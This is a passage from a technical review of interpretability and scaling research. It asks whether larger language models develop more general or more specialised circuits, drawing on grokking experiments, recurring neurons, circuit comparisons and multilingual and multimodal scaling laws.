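Huang and colleagues then trained five language models from the open OLMo family on up to 210 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text. The models had between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. The largest was 64 times as wide as the smallest but only twice as deep, so nearly all the growth was in width.

The researchers added two artificial tasks to the text. They picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to predict a third that indicated whether the first number was smaller. In the addition task, it had to predict the token for the sum of the two numbers, wrapping around at 100. The researchers kept half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for testing. Tasks appeared as often as about 1,000 times in every batch and as rarely as once every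 ten batches.

Larger models learned rarer tasks. They were also accurate on the pairs held out for testing, so they had learned the rule and not just the training examples. On addition, only the larger models grokked, and only when the task was fairly frequent.

When comparison examples were more frequent, models of every size had about the same loss on the comparison task once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text. Larger models learned faster, but size didn't change what they learned. At one comparison example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another and levelled off. A full run at that frequency contains about 50,000 comparison examples, so even the smaller models saw each example in the training half about ten times. The larger models also did better for the same amount of computation, so using more computation doesn't fully explain their advantage.

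Timing also mattered, as adding 100 comparison examples every 100 batches led to a higher task loss than adding one example to each batch. To look for interference directly, Huang and colleagues compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient from the comparison task, using the neurons most involved in the task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters, with a spread of 0.09. In the model with a billion parameters, the average was close to zero and the spread was 0.02. Some of this drop occurs because random directions in a larger space are closer to perpendicular, which is also one way extra width could reduce interference.

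The researchers also checked what the models had learned. For the comparison task, they found a single direction in the model's internal activity that encoded each token's position in the hidden order. When they copied the value along this direction from one input to another, the model's answer changed as it should 96% of the time. For the addition task, they found the same kind of wave-like features that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks, and larger models had more of them.

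The circuit for comparison is more general than a table of memorised pairs, because it works on pairs the model has never seen. It is still more specialised than circuits that serve many tasks, because it helps with one artificial task that occurs nowhere else in the text. Adding width therefore gave the models more general circuits in the first sense and more specialised ones in the second. This agrees with Huang, Hu and colleagues' finding that a network also storing thousands of random facts needed to be very large before it learned the addition rule.

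Huang and colleagues think that memorising helps with rare tasks because a network has to retain individual examples long enough to find what they have in common. The spare capacity that lets a network memorise would then also let it find the rule. They suggest, but didn't test, that the opposite may happen with very common tasks, where a network might move from a rule to memorised answers, as in some of the in-context regression experiments.

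They also present their account as one of several that may all be partly true. Another is that wider networks might start training with more neurons that happen to point towards a useful feature, and so learn rare tasks from fewer examples. The Decoder mentions a further explanation, which attributes the benefits of size to superposition, where features overlap. Features can't usefully overlap in the regression mixture. If they can in language models, there may be no sharp width below which a model learns nothing about a task.

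### Skills in order of use

The idea that networks learn the most useful things first, and get further down the list as they grow, is older than this work. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and a network has either learned it or not. They assume that the $k$-th most useful quantum helps with a fraction of examples proportional to

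$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If each quantum removes the same amount of loss wherever it applies, a network that has learned the first $n$ quanta has a remaining loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the size of the network. The loss then follows a smooth scaling law, even though the network learns each quantum abruptly.

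Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 small tasks, some much more common than others. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Across networks of 10 to 500 neurons, larger networks learned more of the tasks, roughly in order from most to least common, and the loss on each task dropped suddenly at some network size. But in the Pythia family of language models, which ranges from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters by the paper's count, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, each of which helps a little.

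The average loss of the six smaller Pythia models fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. If the quantization model is right, a network ten times as large learns ten times as many quanta, and its last quantum is useful about twelve times less often than the smaller network's last one (calculated from the model's formula). Growth would then mostly add quanta that are rarely useful.

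How often a circuit is used is different from how general it is, so this does not necessarily show that growth favours specialised circuits. A circuit that completes one standard licence text could be used as often as one that helps with dozens of subjects. The model also assumes that every quantum takes up equal capacity, but a general circuit may have a large minimum size, as in the 100-task illustration. If quanta differed in size, a network should learn them in order of usefulness per parameter, so it could learn a large circuit late even if that circuit were widely useful.

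Later work has questioned whether frequency decides the order in which networks learn skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) suggests instead that learning one skill may trigger the next, that broad training may provide what a narrow skill requires, or that language models may learn the components of a task before the whole. If skills depend on one another in these ways, a general circuit may contribute more than its direct effect on the loss, because other circuits need it.

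*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. The quantization model implies that loss falls more slowly with training steps than with parameters, while the domino model implies that the two scaling exponents are equal. According to the paper, equal exponents are closer to published results, though it doesn't claim that the domino model fully describes scaling. The difference may be hard to detect in practice, since with a parameter exponent of 0.083, the quantization model predicts 0.077 for training steps.

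### Adding a feature that tasks share

Huang and colleagues gave every task its own features, and Michaud and colleagues gave every task its own computation. Neither model can therefore show whether a network would rather use one circuit for many tasks or a separate circuit for each. A small extension, which appears in neither paper, allows tasks to share a feature. The utility of a shared feature $s$ is the sum of its utilities in all the tasks that use it:

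$$u_s = \sum_{k \text{ uses } s} \pi_k \lambda_{k,s}$$

Suppose there are 20 equally common tasks. Each has one private feature with a strength of 1, and all 20 use a shared feature with a strength of 0.2. A private feature has a utility of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, and the shared one has a utility of $20 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. The network learns the shared feature first, even though it is five times weaker than the private feature in each task.

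Every further neuron goes to a private feature, so the fraction of the network that the shared feature takes up falls from all of it at width 1 to half at width 2 and about 5% at width 21, where the network has learned everything. At any width, though, the shared feature removes four times as much loss per neuron as a private feature.

The order would reverse in any of these cases:

- The shared feature has a strength below 0.05 in each task.
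- Fewer than five of the tasks use it. With exactly five, the two kinds of feature tie.
- One task makes up more than 20% of the data. The network then learns that task's private feature before the shared one.
- The shared feature needs more than four neurons and does nothing until all of them are in place.

In the last case, the shared feature needs five neurons. This goes beyond the linear network, where every feature takes one neuron, but it is closer to what a general circuit might require. Up to width 20, the best network uses all its neurons for private features. At width 21, the network does equally well with or without the shared feature. From width 22, the best network includes it, at first by giving up three private features. The general circuit therefore appears late as the network grows, as in the 100-task illustration.

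Adding tasks also favours the shared feature. With 100 equally common tasks, its utility is still 0.2 because every task uses it, but the utility of a private feature falls to 0.01, so the shared feature is 20 times as efficient. This agrees with the model of Hubinger and colleagues, in which more varied environments favour the general solution.

In this example the shared and private features remove different parts of the loss, so they compete for neurons but aren't two ways of doing the same thing. They become alternatives if each task's target is a single number that combines its private feature with the shared one. One neuron can then solve one task completely, while a neuron used for what all the tasks have in common helps with every task but solves none. The table shows how much of the total loss of 1.2 is removed at each width by the best network, which starts with the common part,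 and by a network that gives each neuron to one task.

| Width | Common part first | One neuron per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.0 |

The advantage of starting with the common part is large in the narrowest network and disappears at width 20, where either design solves every task.

In the 100-task illustration, adding new tasks as the network grew kept the general circuit ahead, but here it only slows the decline. The ratio is 1.75 with 2 neurons and 20 tasks, and 1.14 with 20 neurons and 200 tasks. Each neuron devoted to one task also carries a little of the shared feature, and 20 of them together can reconstruct most of it for the tasks that have no neuron of their own. This is easy in this model because every task has its own output weights and the network is told which task it faces.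 A language model has to infer the task from the text and uses the same output weights for every task, so circuits built for one task may help less with another.

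## Neurons and circuits in language models of different sizes

Researchers knew every feature in the regression mixture because they had put it there. No complete list of features exists for a language model trained on ordinary text, so researchers look for shared components less directly. Some search for neurons that appear in several independently trained models. Others find the circuits behind particular tasks and compare them across tasks or model sizes.

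Expressivity in these studies means the number of neurons or parameters. The studies describe what trained networks contain, so they can suggest whether general circuits take up more or less of a larger network, but they do not measure whether general circuits are more efficient than specialised ones.

### Neurons that recur in independently trained models

Dravid and colleagues call the neurons that recur "Rosetta Neurons". To find them in two language models, they run the same roughly 10 million tokens of text through both and record how strongly each neuron responds at each token. They then correlate every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. Two neurons match only if each is the neuron in its model most correlated with the other. The comparison covers only neurons in MLP layers.

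They matched models of similar size from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of recurring neurons followed

$$M = cN^{a}$$

where $N$ is the average number of neurons in the matched models, $c$ depends on the families, and $a$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With ten times as many neurons, the formula gives:

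| Exponent $a$ | Recurring neurons | Their share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 of its former value |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 0.40 of its former value |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 0.50 of its former value |

Suppose 10,000 of a small model's 100,000 neurons recur (an invented figure). With an exponent of 0.6, a model ten times as large would have about 40,000 recurring neurons out of 1,000,000. The share would fall from 10% to 4%, and only about 3% of the 900,000 extra neurons would recur.

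The exponent applies to the number of neurons, which grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Over the whole range, parameters increased about 300-fold and neurons about 50-fold. Going by those endpoints, a model with ten times the parameters has about five times the neurons and 2.6 times the recurring neurons.

Larger models have more neurons to match, so the number of matches might rise with size by chance. Dravid and colleagues checked this with untrained networks, which had very few matches and showed no trend with size. They also shuffled the text positions for one model in each pair, so that the correlations compared responses to unrelated words. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again with no trend. A looser matching rule found more pairs but gave similar exponents, as did a stricter rule that required a neuron to recur in three families.

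Vision models of up to 5 billion parameters had exponents in the same range, except in the DINOv3 family, where the number of recurring neurons didn't rise steadily with size. DINOv3's training puts extra constraints on the network's intermediate representations, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that these change how neurons organise features. The scaling law may therefore depend on the training method. The curves for language models also cover only three to six sizes each, so the close fit of the shorter curves is weak evidence that the law continues beyond those sizes.

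### Why the share of recurring neurons might shrink

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model of superposition. If one feature dominates a neuron, another network that learns the same feature is likely to have a neuron that behaves the same way. A neuron that mixes many features is harder to match, because each network mixes them differently. The number of recurring neurons therefore depends on how many features dominate a neuron.

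The model ranks features by importance, much like the utility ranking in the regression mixture. The feature at rank $r$ has an importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. Its isolation score, $s_r$, compares how much of the variation in its best neuron comes from that feature with how much comes from everything else. The network chooses the scores that maximise

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

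where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a very mixed feature helps a lot, while cleaning up an already clean one helps less. The limit on the total reflects the assumption that a network's capacity for clean neurons grows in proportion to its size. The solution is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features ranked above a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows roughly as $N^{1/\beta}$. A feature recurs if its score is above some fixed threshold, so the number of recurring neurons grows at the same rate. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.67.

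The table shows an invented example with $\beta = 2$ and a threshold of 3. The total available for isolation is 145 in the small network and 16,250 in the large one, about 112 times as much.

| Rank of feature | Score in the small network | Score in the large network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 |
| 5 | 3 | 399 |
| 10 | 0 | 99 |
| 50 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Five features reach the threshold in the small network and 50 in the large one, so 112 times the capacity gives ten times as many recurring neurons. About 90% of the large network's capacity goes to the five features that recurred in the small one. Those features are so important that making their neurons even cleaner is worthwhile despite diminishing returns.

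This explains why the exponent might be below 1, but it doesn't predict the value, because nobody has measured $\beta$ independently. The model also assumes that there are always more features than neurons and that separately trained networks rank the features in roughly the same way. Dravid and colleagues recovered the predicted exponents in a simulation, but they had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons. The simulation therefore tests their matching method and can't show that real networks divide their capacity like this. The researchers say the result has yet to be derived from the training process.

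A feature's importance doesn't show whether it is general or specialised, as with the quanta of Michaud and colleagues. So the shrinking share of recurring neurons is not, by itself, a sign that larger networks favour specialised circuits.

### More selective and more specialised

The model also predicts that recurring neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the other neurons stay mixed. To test this in language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether each neuron's output pointed strongly towards a small set of tokens or weakly towards many. The average selectivity of recurring neurons rose with model size in the Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, while that of other neurons stayed near zero.

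For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained all 20 of the images that activated a neuron most. As model size increased, the fraction of neurons that passed rose among recurring neurons and fell among the others. This measure is rough but has some predictive value. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at predicting which new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing.

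Recurring neurons were also more specialised by subject in larger models. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that activated each recurring neuron most and sorted them by type of document. In larger Pythia models, more of these passages were code or mathematics, relative to how common such text was, and fewer were general prose or conversation. Other neurons showed no comparable shift. The Pythia models all trained on the same mixture of text, so the larger ones had not seen more code.

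One recurring neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters responds to JavaScript. The researchers used its activity to pick functions from a collection covering six programming languages, in which JavaScript made up about 6% of the tokens. This method selected nearly all the JavaScript and little else, with an F1 score (which combines completeness and accuracy) of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.06 for random selection. Using a non-recurring neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored only 0.09, because this often selected other web languages such as PHP.

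A neuron can recur across models without being general across tasks. The JavaScript neuron, for example, recurs in an independently trained model but helps with only a narrow range of text. If recurring neurons become more specialised by subject as models grow, counting them could overstate how much general machinery larger models gain.

The evidence for specialisation has limits too. The passages that activate a neuron most don't show everything it does, and a neuron that responds mainly to code could still help with many different programming tasks.

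### The same task in models of different sizes

Counting neurons doesn't show what they do together. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence about whole circuits, using four simple tasks and Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

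Models of different sizes used similar algorithms and similar types of attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text). These heads appeared after similar amounts of training. For example, the heads that copy the right name into the answer emerged after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens. During training, some heads took over functions from others without changing the overall algorithm.

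Circuits in larger models had more components but could take up a smaller share of the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the circuits for a copying task contained about 31% of the possible connections in a model with 70 million parameters and about 3% in one with 1.4 billion. The larger model has far more possible connections, so the number in a circuit still rose, from roughly 400 to 2,300 (calculated from the percentages). The comparison is approximate because the researchers chose a different cutoff for keeping connections in each model.

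Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn. Their results suggest that larger models solve these tasks in much the same way, which is useful to anyone studying small models to learn about large ones. The results don't show what larger models do with their remaining capacity.

### Different tasks in the same model

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, true-or-false logic and science questions, in five models with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts that seemed to matter most to the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half the examples.

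They did this twice, first with large parts (attention heads and entire MLP blocks), then with single MLP neurons. They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate how much each part mattered. Consistency is the typical share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the extra accuracy a task loses when the researchers disable its own circuit instead of another task's.

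| Parts | Method | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When circuits are made of large parts of the model, the model appears to use much the same circuit for every task. Disabling one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons hardly overlapped between tasks, except for two closely related sets of science questions, and disabling one mostly harmed its own task. The main exception was the John and Mary task, whose accuracy didn't change when the researchers disabled its neuron circuit.

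These results are compatible because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks can use different neurons in the same block without sharing a computation. Circuits will therefore tend to look more general when measured in large components than in individual neurons, whatever the size of the model.

A part can also be necessary for every task without containing a procedure the tasks share. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One of the heads mostly attended to the start of the text, regardless of the task. Li and Subramani treat this as preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery, which might do basic work such as converting tokens into a usable form. Such parts are general in that many tasks need them, but an addition circuit and a logic circuit that both depend on them could still be quite separate.

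The addition circuit did have large parts of its own. Disabling the parts that were not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, disabling the parts exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

The choice of method sometimes affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, when built from large parts, had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. So a comparison between models would be hard to interpret unless researchers used the same method and the same kind of part throughout.

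The models were too similar in size to reveal a trend. Li and Subramani note that a larger model might have enough capacity to give each task a circuit that is stable across examples and distinct from the circuits for other tasks. That would be evidence for specialised circuits, but they did not test this possibility. Their tasks also had short answers, so the results may not apply to tasks that take several steps.

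### Different circuits that do the same work

Even a clear trend in overlap could be misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found such a trend across five Pythia models, but it mostly disappeared when the researchers tested what the circuits could do. In the main task, which was copying, the model read a sequence of unrelated words, then saw part of the sequence again and had to supply the word that came next the first time.

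As with subject-verb agreement, the researchers extracted circuits from different frequency bands. They used four bands, ranging from rare to very common words, plus a mixture of all four, and repeated each extraction three times on fresh examples. About three-quarters of a circuit's connections appeared in the circuits for all five conditions in the smallest model, compared with about a quarter in the largest, which makes the largest model look much more specialised.

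They then tested whether the connections found for one band helped only on that band. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found for one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 points on the others. The transfer rate is the second gain divided by the first, which is 97% here.

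| Parameters | Connections common to all five conditions | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 73.7% | 81.4% |
| 160 million | 50.7% | 92.6% |
| 410 million | 36.4% | 96.4% |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 94.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 27.2% | 97.0% |

Repeated extractions help explain the mismatch. When the researchers extracted a circuit three times from the same band, only 21 to 27% of the connections in the largest model appeared in all three versions, compared with 68 to 73% in the smallest, but the versions performed almost equally well. A network can have several routes for the same information, and the search algorithm may keep a different one each time. If larger networks have more routes, their circuits will overlap less even when they do the same work.

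The rising transfer rate is weaker evidence that larger models are more general. The smallest model's accuracy on the task was only 30 to 67%, so its circuits may have been noisier. The trend also depended on how the researchers disabled the connections outside a circuit. When they replaced each signal with its average, the transfer rate was higher in the smallest model (87%) than in the largest (66%). That result is also hard to interpret, because the common connections alone barely worked in the larger models under this method. The study found no reliable sign of separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but it didn't establish that sharing increases with model size.

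Finding no specialisation is informative only if the test would detect specialisation where it exists. The control experiment used small transformers trained on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six trained networks, disabling parts of the network confirmed directly that the two rules relied on different components. The procedure that had found no specialisation in the copying task detected it in these networks, both in the structure of the circuits and in what they could do.

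The control used very different rules, though, so the test might miss subtler specialisation. The smallest accuracy advantage it could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also compared connections between whole components, so it couldn't detect whether tasks used different neurons or features within a component, which is where Li and Subramani found most of the differences between tasks.

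The way researchers score a circuit can hide such problems. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised the accuracy of the common connections by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. A small shared circuit could therefore look almost complete in a large model because connections outside it produced most of the accuracy.

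### Do larger models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that different networks are converging on a common way of representing the world as they become larger and more capable. It treats two networks as well aligned if an input has many of the same nearest neighbours in both, meaning the other inputs that each network represents as most similar to it.

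Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more closely aligned with one another. Better language models were also more closely aligned with vision models when the language models read captions of the images. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options.
- A larger network can represent more functions, so it is more likely to be able to reach a good representation that other networks also reach.
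- Networks are biased towards simple solutions, and the bias may be stronger in larger ones.

The second reason is a direct argument that expressivity favours shared representations. It assumes that there is one best representation and that training can find it. The measured alignment between language and vision models was also low, at most about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment with a lot of noise or weak alignment with important differences still to explain.

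The work on recurring neurons tests a narrower version of the claim. Larger models had more neurons in common than smaller ones, which fits convergence, but these made up a smaller share of each model's neurons. The smaller share doesn't refute the hypothesis, because two networks can represent the same inputs as similar while spreading the information over their neurons differently.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenged the assumption that networks that perform well have well-organised representations. They studied small networks that each draw one picture by calculating the colour at every position. People had evolved some of these networks on the website Picbreeder by choosing the pictures they liked over many generations. Kumar and colleagues trained others with gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

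The networks produced almost identical pictures in different ways. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth without spoiling the rest. In the trained network, similar changes tended to distort several parts of the skull at once. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it computes one idea in several unconnected places, and entangled, because unrelated ideas interfere with one another. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which could limit how well those models generalise and keep learning.

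The main difficulty is generalising from these networks to language models. A network that draws one picture has no other task that could use a well-organised skull, so its training puts little pressure on it to develop general parts. The evolved networks also descended from networks that drew many other pictures, which may have favoured parts that were easy to reuse. The comparison therefore shows that very different representations can produce the same output, but not how a network trained on many tasks changes as it grows.

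Li and Subramani's models seem to use mostly different neurons for different examples of one task. This low consistency between neuron circuits could be a sign of fracture, in which one computation is divided among several places. But the copying experiments show that different parts can do the same work, so low overlap isn't enough to establish fracture. Superposition differs from fracture in that it puts several features in one neuron. The mixed neurons that make up a growing share of larger models may reflect either fracture or superposition, and measuring selectivity doesn't show which.

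## One broad model or several narrow ones

If general circuits save resources, one model trained on many kinds of data should need fewer resources than a set of narrow models that do the same work. Researchers can test this more easily than they can compare circuits, because they only have to measure loss and resource use. But the evidence is less direct, since a broad model may contain many specialised circuits. Here a more expressive model is one with more parameters, and an efficient model is one that reaches a given loss with fewer parameters, less training data or less computation.

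### Adding languages to a model

Training on several languages can improve a model's performance on each one, because languages share vocabulary, grammar and facts about the world. But adding languages to a model of fixed size often makes it worse at the ones it already covered, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) found this effect in a model that rewrites informal spelling in standard form. Average performance per language was highest when the model covered two or three languages. With 12 languages, it had fallen by about 40%, even though the training data grew with each language. When the total amount of data was fixed, it fell by about 52%.

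To find out how much extra capacity would prevent the decline, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50 languages, in equal amounts. They fitted the loss on each language with

$$L = A K^{\phi} N^{-\alpha} + B K^{\psi} D_t^{-\beta} + L_\infty$$

This formula adds $K$, the number of languages, to the usual scaling law for a model with $N$ parameters. $D_t$ is the number of training tokens in the language concerned, and $L_\infty$ is the unavoidable loss. The exponent $\phi$ was 0.11, so adding languages increases the part of the loss that depends on model size. The exponent $\psi$ was $-0.04$, so each language needs slightly less data of its own when the model also learns others.

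If the number of languages grows by a factor of $r$, keeping the loss on each language the same with the least compute requires $r^{\phi/\alpha}$ times as many parameters and $r^{1+\psi/\beta}$ times as many tokens in total. For four times as many languages, Longpre and colleagues calculate factors of 1.4 and 2.74. If a model with 2 billion parameters was trained on 100 billion tokens in 12 languages, a model that covers 48 languages equally well would need 2.8 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens. Each language would get 5.7 billion tokens instead of 8.3 billion.

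The alternative is to train four separate models with 12 languages each. The table compares the two options using figures calculated from the factors above, with the original model counted as 1.

| | Stored parameters | Training tokens | Training computation | Computation per token when in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with 12 languages each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| One model with 48 languages | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

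The broad model needs about a third of the storage and two-thirds of the data, but it saves almost no training computation and takes 40% more computation to run. Whether breadth is efficient therefore depends on which resource is scarce.

None of these ratios changes with model size, because $N$ does not appear in $r^{\phi/\alpha}$. Adding languages raises the loss by less in larger models, as Longpre and colleagues observed, because the whole capacity term shrinks. Four times as many languages always makes that term about 16% larger. If the term is 0.40 in a small model, the penalty is about 0.07. In a model ten times as large, the term is about 0.14 and the penalty about 0.02 (using the $\alpha$ implied by the factor of 1.4). The penalty is two-thirds smaller, but both models would still need 40% more parameters to remove it. A shrinking penalty is therefore not enough to show that larger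 models use their parameters more efficiently to cover additional languages.

A newer formula allows the ratio to change. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, let the exponent on model size depend on the number of languages. Together with a term that links model size to data, this cut the prediction error on held-out configurations by 27%. The required increase in parameters may therefore not be quite constant, but the better fit doesn't show whether it rises or falls with size. Dag and colleagues also found that enlarging a model until its average loss recovers can leave many of the original languages worse off. (Dividing a network into separate expert parts helped too, with 32 experts removing 83% of the penalty for going from 12 languages to 200.)

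Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages and found more direct evidence that size helps. In larger models, languages that helped each other helped slightly more, and languages that interfered with each other interfered much less.

They also compared training a new model for a single language with continuing to train a multilingual one. With 2 billion parameters, continuing from the multilingual model gave lower loss until between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. After that, the new model was better. The computation needed to reach this crossover grew roughly as $N^{1.65}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Since training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, a model ten times as large would need about 4.5 times as many tokens to reach it. The benefit of starting from a multilingual model therefore lasts for more tokens in larger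 models, but if training data grew in proportion to model size, the new model would still be better above some size. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the multilingual model.

In principle, adding languages could require even less extra capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's representations only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages, so each doubling would require the same increase. The paper still finds the curse in practice, and its severity varies with data, computing power and evaluation method. Some of the curse may therefore come from how models learn rather than from a need for separate machinery.

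### What languages share inside a model

A model that learns four times as many languages with only 40% more parameters must be sharing something between them. This could be a general procedure or something more superficial. Longpre and colleagues scored how much each language helped another, with zero meaning no effect. Most pairs interfered with each other, but a common script reduced the interference. Pairs with the same script averaged $-0.23$, while pairs with different scripts averaged $-0.39$. Sharing a script mattered more than belonging to the same language family. They conclude that shared word fragments are a primary reason why languages help each other.

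In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, and recorded which features became active. The overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers. The researchers reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model. The difference was especially clear for languages with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese, where shared spelling can't explain the overlap.

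This is some of the best direct evidence that larger models have more general parts, but it compares only two models, which may differ in more than size. The researchers also identified the features using a simplified copy of each model, which reproduces the original imperfectly. A model could also activate the same feature for two languages and then process it with different circuits. The result is compatible with the shrinking share of recurring neurons that Dravid and colleagues found, because they looked for neurons shared between separately trained models, whereas Anthropic looked for features shared between languages within one model.

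### From competition to mutual benefit

Text, speech and images have less in common than two languages do, so a model that learns several of them might be expected to lose more. In an early study of such mixtures, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, proposed that competition can turn into mutual benefit above some size. They fitted the loss of a model trained equally on data types $i$ and $j$ with

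$$L = \frac{L_i + L_j}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(|D_i|+|D_j|)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

Here $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the losses of two models of the same size, each trained on one type. $C_{ij}$ is the benefit from what the two types have in common, and the last two terms are the increase in loss from competition. These two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, while $C_{ij}$ stays the same. The "competition barrier" is the point at which their sum equals $C_{ij}$.

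For example, suppose the benefit is 0.10, the data term is 0.02, and the model-size term is 0.16 at 1 billion parameters. The mixed model does worse than the separate ones by 0.08. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is 0.3, the model-size term falls to 0.08 at 10 billion parameters, and the mixed model reaches the barrier, where it matches the separate ones. Any larger mixed model does better.

For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that reaching the barrier with the least compute would take a model with 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. This was a good test because they had fitted the formula to models of at most 6.7 billion parameters, but it was a single large run on one pair of data types. The formula also guarantees a crossover for every pair with a positive $C_{ij}$,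 because the penalty terms shrink with size and $C_{ij}$ does not.

Later researchers have not confirmed that mixtures in general have such a point. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 experiments with text, images and audio on models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. The effects were often one-sided. Training on images interfered strongly with learning audio, while training on audio had almost no effect on learning text or images. Text and images interfered with each other. A single crossover point for each pair would hide these differences, because a mixture can help a model learn one type of data while making it worse at learning the other.

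Their formula also makes a different assumption about size. In place of the actual number of parameters, it uses an effective number for each data type $m$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{c_m(1-h_m)}$$

where $h_m$ is that type's share of the data and $c_m$ is a fitted constant. If $c_m$ is $-0.5$ and the type makes up half the data, it has the use of about 78% of the parameters in a small model and 78% in a large one. A separate factor makes each token of a type worth more or less depending on the rest of the mixture. If both effects are harmful, a larger model loses less from mixing but never gains from it. A crossover requires the other data to help in one way while harming in the other. Khandelwal and colleagues predicted eight of nine losses in three further runs to within 2.6%, so their formula fits well without a fixed benefit like $C_{ij}$.

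In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), the difference in loss between data mixtures shrank with model size for image captions but hardly changed for text. According to the fitted exponents, making a model ten times larger reduces the difference to about a third of its original size for captions and to 95% for text.

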